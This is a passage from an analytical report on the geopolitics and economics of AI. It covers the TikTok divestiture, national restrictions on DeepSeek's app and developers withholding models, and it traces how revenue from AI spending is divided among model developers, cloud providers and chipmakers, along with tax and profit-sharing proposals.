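These disputes suggest that power over a product area still lies mostly with whoever holds the customer accounts. An assistant made by the same company as the phone is better placed. 林 reports that Google says Gemini can act across more than 40 apps on Android. In September 2025 an American judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute Gemini, but let it keep paying for default placement. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival assistants the same access to Android features.

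### What the TikTok case showed

A government gains power from a firm's users only if it can make the firm act against the firm's commercial interest and the users stay anyway, because they don't notice or have no better alternative. American officials feared that both conditions held for TikTok, ByteDance's video application, which had about 170 million American users. They worried that Chinese law could oblige ByteDance to hand over those users' data, and that Beijing might secretly influence which videos they saw.

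In April 2024 Congress passed a law that gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's American business. After that, app stores and hosting companies that kept serving it would face heavy fines. Two days before the deadline, the Supreme Court upheld the law because of the danger from data collection, without deciding whether fear of manipulated content would have been enough to justify it. TikTok went offline in the United States for less than a day, and President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement.

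A new company took over TikTok's American operation in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15 percent of it, and ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent. Oracle guards the data, and the new company retrains the recommendation system on American users' data. But the new company still licenses that system from ByteDance, whose other businesses continue to run TikTok's advertising and online shopping in the United States. The settlement therefore addressed data and content but left much of the commercial power over the product area with ByteDance.

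The evidence of misuse was uneven. ByteDance admitted in 2022 that employees had looked up journalists' TikTok data to find the source of leaks. That proved the company could misuse the data, but it did so to protect itself, and nobody showed that Beijing had ordered it. The American government told a federal appeals court that it had no specific intelligence that China had coerced TikTok into manipulating what Americans saw, and pointed instead to ByteDance's compliance with Chinese censorship demands elsewhere. Researchers at Rutgers University found fewer posts on subjects sensitive to Beijing on TikTok than on Instagram, but the two applications' users differ in age and country, which could explain some of the gap.

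Beijing's clearest influence was over the sale. It had placed recommendation algorithms under export control in 2020, so ByteDance could not transfer TikTok's without permission, and that permission became part of trade talks between the two governments. Within days of the change of owner, some American users complained that TikTok was suppressing criticism of Trump. The company blamed a power failure at a data centre. Outsiders could not easily check either claim, and this difficulty makes a recommendation system a plausible tool of influence for any government that can pressure its owner.

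TikTok is in one respect a stronger example than an AI assistant of an application that gives power over a product area, because its creators and audiences keep each other on the platform. But an assistant may know more about each user and can act on their behalf.

### Restrictions on the DeepSeek application

Governments moved much faster against DeepSeek's chatbot than Congress had against TikTok.

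| Place | Date | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 2025 | The privacy regulator barred DeepSeek from processing Italians' data, after the app had left Italian app stores |
| Australia | February 2025 | The government banned the app from its own devices |
| South Korea | February 2025 | DeepSeek suspended new downloads at the privacy regulator's request and resumed them in April after changes |
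| Germany | June 2025 | Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content |

None of these measures removed R1's weights from the internet, so a company in Milan could still download them and build a product that kept its data in Italy. Leaving the weights alone made sense because the regulators were mainly concerned with where personal data went, but it also left in place any political slant that training had put into the weights.

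South Korea's case also shows that a regulator can win concessions short of a ban. DeepSeek changed its privacy practices to return to a market it had only just entered, and a firm with more to lose there would presumably concede more.

### Keeping the best models for products

Foreign companies can build their own applications only if somebody sells or gives them a model. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that the leading American developers may stop selling access to their best models. It also argues, as Evans does, that competition will push down the price of access and leave most of the profit to the best products. A developer with a narrow lead might then benefit from keeping its newest model for its own products, so that competitors have to build theirs with last year's technology.

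AI companies have taken small steps in this direction. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude while OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the coding company. That September OpenAI offered GPT-5-Codex in its own coding products about a week before selling access to the model through its API.

A full withdrawal would be expensive. The API brought in most of Anthropic's revenue at the time of the RAND study, and customers could take their business to any developer that kept selling. The plan pays only if

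extra product profit during the lead > API profit lost

Open models are about three months behind, so a developer that withheld its models would have to profit from its lead quickly, unless every leading developer did the same at once. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has rejected withholding models, saying "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

If it happened anyway, countries that rely on buying access would lose a supplier, and their application companies would be at a disadvantage. The Kenyan company behind the clinic's assistant would have to use an open model while competing with an American product built on a better one. Chinese open weights would therefore become more valuable to Kenya. The clinic might buy the American product, and its records and routines would then move into an application that is much harder to replace than a model. In this way, a small lead in models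 that is too brief to matter much by itself could become a lasting position in applications.

### What regulators can reach

Applications are also the easiest layer for a government to act on. It can't produce advanced chips at will or recall published model weights, but it can order app stores to remove a product, fine a local office, or stop advertisers and banks from dealing with the owner. India banned TikTok overnight in June 2020, when the app had about 200 million users there. The ban ended whatever influence Beijing had in India through TikTok, and many of the users moved to the American-owned Instagram and YouTube.

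Regulators can also change the terms on which a product operates instead of banning it. After competition authorities in Italy, Brazil and the European Union challenged Meta's rule against rival chatbots on WhatsApp, Meta offered in March 2026 to allow them back in Europe for a year, for a fee. Brcic proposes a law that would let users take an assistant's memory to a competitor, much as people can keep their phone number when they switch carriers.

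Brcic also acknowledges that this approach is limited because a vendor may leave a small market, and he suggests that small countries bargain together. Kenya, for example, has far less to offer Google than the European Union does. The vendor's home government can also intervene. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. A government that depends on American chips might hesitate to regulate an American assistant, even though it has the legal power to do so.

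Nobody has yet shown that an assistant can determine which sellers succeed. Showing this would require a case where a leading assistant stops recommending some sellers for reasons unrelated to quality or price. Suppose ChatGPT stopped recommending Kenyan hotels after a dispute between the United States and Kenya, but kept recommending similar hotels in Tanzania. If ChatGPT users' total bookings at the Kenyan hotels fell and stayed down for a year, the assistant would control access to those travellers, and the American government would have a way to use that control. If the bookings recovered through search engines, travel sites and other assistants, OpenAI and the American government would have little power over the hotel trade, even with ChatGPT's billion users.

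## Who receives the profits, and do they become national advantage?

OpenAI is not yet profitable, even though ChatGPT has a billion users. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. That loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Even without that pay, OpenAI spent $2.09 for every dollar it received. Investors covered the difference, and much of their money probably went to the companies that supply OpenAI with computing power.

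A large market share can therefore enrich a firm's suppliers more than the firm, and those suppliers may be in another country.

### A dollar's route down the stack

Suppose the Kenyan company behind the Nairobi clinic's assistant switches to Claude and pays Anthropic a dollar. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, reports that Anthropic took in $2.08 in the June quarter of 2026 for every dollar it spent on computing, including training new models. At that rate, about 48 cents of the Kenyan company's dollar goes to computing. Anthropic keeps 8 cents as operating profit and spends the other 44 on staff and other expenses.

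Most of the 48 cents goes to cloud companies. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, kept about 35 percent of its revenue as operating profit in 2025. At that rate, a cloud company would keep 17 cents and spend 31. Arpu's *Where is the AI Money Actually Going?* cites an estimate by the investment firm Bridgewater that chips take about 56 percent of spending on AI infrastructure. If that share applied to the 31 cents, roughly 17 cents would go to a chip designer. If that designer is Nvidia, it keeps about 12 cents and pays about 4 to the companies that make its processors and memory. Those companies would keep between 2 and 3 cents at TSMC's margins.

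This estimate is rough, because AWS's margin covers ordinary cloud services as well as AI, and Anthropic runs many of its models on chips designed by Google and Amazon, which keep part of what Nvidia would have earned. But on these figures, American companies collect most of the profit from each dollar a Kenyan customer spends, and the cloud company and Nvidia each earn more of it than Anthropic does.

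The table shows the accounts behind the sketch. Nvidia's figures come from the company itself, and TSMC's come from *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026). *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures from its stock market filing. The AWS figures come from Amazon's annual accounts, and MiniMax's come from its Hong Kong prospectus.

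| Company and period | Revenue | Operating margin | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, quarter to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 67% | Published, unaudited |
| TSMC, third quarter of 2026 | $46.7 billion | 58.7% | Published, unaudited |
| AWS, 2025 | About $129 billion | About 35% | Audited |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | −3%, or 15% adjusted | Published, unaudited |
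| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | −109% adjusted | Press reports of investor documents |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53 million | About −350%, adjusted net loss | Audited |

The audited figures are also the oldest. TSMC's results include chips for phones and other products. Memory makers are doing about as well as Nvidia by gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making their products. Suzuki Shoten's *Decomposing the AI Value Chain in the Agentic Era* puts the gross margin of the American company Micron at 74.4 percent in a quarter early in 2026. Nvidia's latest was 74.8 percent. Applications have no comparable accounts because developers report products like ChatGPT and Claude Code together with the rest of their business.

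Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic is not quite comparable either. When a cloud company sells their models, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, while OpenAI sometimes counts only its own share. If a customer paid $100 and the cloud company kept $20, Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and $20 of cost, and OpenAI would record $80 of revenue, but their profit would be the same.

### Why profit collects where supply is short

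The economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, argue that model developers are caught between customers who can leave at any time and suppliers with little competition. A seller can charge at most

price of the next-best alternative + what the buyer would lose by using it

A company that needs the most advanced chips often has to wait. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite projections that AI chips, which used 9 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2025, would take 60 percent in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027. Nvidia and the big cloud companies have already reserved capacity years ahead, and a newcomer cannot quickly get the same terms.

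Models have closer substitutes. When Garicano and Saa-Requejo wrote, a million output tokens cost $1.15 from the open-weight model MiniMax M2.5 and $25 from Claude Opus 4.6. They think the cheaper model limits the more expensive one's price. That limit evidently still allowed a large gap, since some customers were willing to pay at least $23.85 more for Claude.

Developers also have little time to earn back what a model cost. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a CNAS paper, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) point out that within months of a leading model's release, a better closed model and a comparable open one usually appear.

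profit on a model = monthly earnings after running costs × months before it is matched − training cost

If a model cost $3 billion to train and earned $500 million a month, its developer would need six months to break even. If an open model matched it after four months, the developer would still be $1 billion short, though it would probably keep some customers after that. Gertz and Kilcrease add that if followers can copy leaders this cheaply, the leaders may lose their reason to pay for the next advance.

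Anthropic's accounts partly contradict the prediction that models will become low-margin goods. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.28 billion. That is a margin of about 85 percent, the same figure given in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* (Palazzolo).

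Most of that margin is spent on staying ahead. Kahn puts computing for research at $9.7 billion over the same six months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives $8.9 billion for all computing and infrastructure, which fits better with the $2.08 of revenue per dollar. The lower total would still leave about $6.5 billion for research and other uses, well over twice the cost of serving customers. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare this to the British company EMI, which invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, reinvested its revenue to keep its lead, and had to be rescued by 1980.

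Anthropic's third-quarter results show pressure from both customers and suppliers. Lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million, and computing capacity bought at short notice cost much more than capacity under long contracts. Its adjusted margin fell from 19 to 15 percent. The operating loss of $567 million is a poorer measure of this pressure because it includes about $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity.

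SemiAnalysis thinks profit is now moving towards model developers. It says infrastructure companies captured all the value in AI from 2023 to 2025, but Nvidia and TSMC have since kept their prices steady while models have become much more valuable. Nvidia's gross margin has indeed stayed close to 75 percent, and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that the company expects it to fall to 71 or 72 percent next quarter. Garicano and Saa-Requejo suggest that Nvidia and TSMC hold prices down to make the market grow. If so, they could raise prices later, at least while buyers have no alternative. Gertz and Kilcrease cite Epoch AI data in which other chip designers had about a third of the market by the end of 2025, so Nvidia may not have that option for long.

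The cloud companies' profits are the hardest to judge, because they depend on how long chips last. If a $30,000 chip brings in $12,000 a year after electricity and other running costs, the yearly profit is $7,000 when the chip's price is spread over six years, but only $2,000 when it is spread over three. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a draft paper, argues that companies write AI chips off over five or six years although they are useful for one to three. Rental prices in early 2026 are evidence against this, since they were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which first shipped in 2022. But a shortage can keep old chips in use longer than usual, so the paper's estimate may prove more accurate once the shortage ends.

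### Market share that earns little

Chinese developers have a large share of use and a small share of revenue. Gertz and Kilcrease cite an estimate that open-weight models have about 30 percent of the market and cost about 90 percent less than closed ones. If the 30 percent refers to use, open models would receive only about 4 percent of the money:

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.04

Their developers would get less than that, because other companies can run the models and keep the fees.

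Moonshot is trying to collect some of those fees by making large providers of Kimi K3 negotiate terms. A provider with annual sales of $20 million or less can offer the model without a deal. If a provider with $100 million in sales from the model agreed to pay a hypothetical 10 percent, Moonshot would receive $10 million without using any of its own scarce chips.

How much Moonshot can charge providers depends on the alternatives. DeepSeek has published major models under a licence that requires no payment, so a provider that dislikes Moonshot's terms can promote DeepSeek's models instead. Feldgoise and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report from September that Moonshot was aiming for $2 billion in annualised sales. Even at that level, its revenue would be about 3 percent of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue.

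Publishing a model can also earn money indirectly, as it does for Alibaba when Qwen brings customers to its cloud. But estimates based on downloads or tokens will greatly overstate what a country's developers earn.

### What companies do with the profit

People who hold the ecosystem view expect foreign sales to pay for the next generation of technology. Nvidia's latest quarter offers only limited support for this. Its operating expenses, including research, were $9.2 billion, while it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and buybacks. If it had lost another $2.4 billion in sales, as much as it once sold in China in a quarter, it could have bought back fewer shares instead of cutting research. It expects $130 billion in revenue next quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing products to China.

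Some of the money strengthens Nvidia's position. Its commitments to suppliers, which have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, reserve factory capacity that rivals might have used. It has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, so an American chip company would own the main channel through which Chinese models spread, though developers can publish their weights elsewhere.

OpenAI shows that a company can also fund expensive research without making a profit, as long as investors expect one later. American firms have access to far more private investment. Garicano and Saa-Requejo put private investment in AI in 2025 at $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures leave out state funding, which matters more in China, but they suggest that a lost sale harms a Chinese developer more than an American one.

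A company's interests can also conflict with its country's. Gertz and Kilcrease note that chipmakers want to sell wherever demand is growing, including China, while Washington wants to keep most advanced computing power at home. On Amodei's view of the competition, profit from chip sales to China is a poor measure of national advantage, because the computing power may be worth much more to the buyer than the price.

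### Tax and the government's cut

A government can collect part of a company's profit through tax. Nvidia's net income was $12.2 billion below its operating income in the latest quarter, and most of that difference was probably tax. The US federal tax rate on company profits is 21 percent, but a deduction lowers it to about 14 percent on some export income. The government can therefore collect less tax per dollar of profit from foreign sales than from domestic ones.

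The Trump administration has also tried to take a direct share of revenue from chip sales to China. It first asked for 15 percent of Nvidia's H20 revenue in August 2025, but the legal basis was weak because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for export licence applications. Nvidia said later that month that the government had not published a rule for collecting the money. Nvidia's H20 sales in the following quarter were only about $50 million, so a 15 percent share would have been about $7.5 million.

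For the H200, the administration used a different law, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president put tariffs on imports that threaten national security. In January 2026 Trump used it to impose a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, with exemptions for uses such as American data centres. H200s made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States for testing before they go to China, so the government collects its share as an import tariff.

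No total for what the tariff has raised seems to have been published. If it applied to the full price of the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in one quarter, it would have raised $600 million, about a twentieth of the $12.2 billion gap in Nvidia's latest accounts. Nvidia has since stopped those shipments. The arrangement also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that it restricts on security grounds.

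### Workers and shareholders

AI developers employ few people relative to their revenue. Lorica reports that Anthropic's annual revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to over $6.6 million within twelve months. Its employees are well paid and spend much of their income locally, but wages from companies like this reach a small part of the population.

A company's shareholders may live abroad. Foreign investors own roughly 70 percent of TSMC, while a Taiwanese government fund owns about 6 percent. On that basis, about $17 billion of TSMC's $24 billion profit in the third quarter belonged to investors outside Taiwan. Taiwan still gets the factories, the engineers' wages and the tax revenue. It also gets diplomatic influence from making chips that other countries cannot replace for years, which it would keep even if foreigners owned every share.

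American companies have a larger proportion of domestic owners, but profits can rise without most Americans benefiting much. Employees' pay and benefits make up only about half of the country's gross domestic income. That share began drifting down around 1970, long before today's AI, and the figure does not show how much of the decline, if any, is due to AI.

Workers' total pay can rise even as their share of national income falls. If national income grew by 4 percent while the workers' share fell from 50 to 48.5 percent, their total pay would rise by about 1 percent and everyone else's income by about 7 percent. The country would be richer, but most households live mainly on wages and would gain little.

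### What importing countries gain

Lower prices benefit buyers, including foreign ones. Suppose the Kenyan company pays $100,000 a year for a closed model and replaces it with an equally good open one that costs $10,000 a year. The $90,000 it saves can go to its owners, its staff or the clinic, and most of it will probably stay in Kenya. The American supplier loses $90,000 in revenue. If the lower price also lets the company serve clinics that could not afford the assistant before, Kenya gains more than the supplier loses.

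Falling AI prices are a clearer loss for American developers than for the United States as a whole, because American businesses are among the largest users of AI and pay less. The $600 million that price cuts and discounts took from Anthropic's revenue growth went to its customers, many of whom are American.

Users gain only if they can put AI to work, which Garicano and Saa-Requejo think is the harder part. From 2009 the United States spent $27 billion moving hospital records onto computers. More than a decade later, doctors were spending about half their day filling them in. On this view, Kenya could gain more from reorganising its clinics around an ordinary model than from access to the best one.

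### Proposals to share the gains

Some proposals would move part of the profit itself across borders. The most detailed is a tax rule known as Amount A, which about 140 countries negotiated through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It would apply to very large companies and let the countries where their customers are tax a quarter of any profit above 10 percent of revenue. Using operating profit as a rough guide, Nvidia's latest quarter would give

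0.25 × (77.5 − 0.1 × 115.8) ≈ $16.5 billion

for those countries to tax. OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing, because they made losses. Much of Nvidia's amount would stay in the United States, where many of its customers are. The rule never took effect, and in January 2025 Trump declared that the OECD tax deal had no force in the United States.

The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, relies instead on AI companies promising in advance to give away part of their profits if those became enormous. In one illustrative version, a company would give 1 percent of any profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of the world's economic output, and a larger share above that. Nvidia is already in that range. Its profits are about $260 billion a year at its latest rate, and the world economy is about $120 trillion. It would owe about $1.4 billion a year, or 17 cents for each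 person on Earth. No major developer is known to have adopted the clause.

These plans work only if the companies and countries that receive the profits agree to give some up. They are more likely to promise this before the profits arrive, but an early promise is also easier to abandon. Importing countries can act alone by taxing foreign companies' local sales, but the United States has threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports in response.

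Garicano and Saa-Requejo would avoid the problem by protecting low prices. They want middle-sized powers to fund a shared open-weight model one or two steps behind the best, so that no supplier could raise prices or cut off access without losing customers. One reader of their essay objected that Europe has no reason to pay for another model if competition already makes models cheap. That criticism is fair while several developers compete, but the shared model is insurance in case they stop. The countries sharing it would also need chips to run it, and most of the profit on those chips would go abroad.

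### A test for after the shortage

The chip shortage makes it hard to tell whether foreign profits strengthen a country, because Nvidia can replace almost any customer it loses. A better test will come if supply catches up and a large foreign market then closes to American chips for political reasons. If Nvidia responded by cutting research and orders for new factory capacity, and its next chips came later or improved less than planned, foreign sales would have been funding America's lead. If it kept its research and orders unchanged and bought back fewer shares instead, the main losers would be its shareholders, wherever they live.
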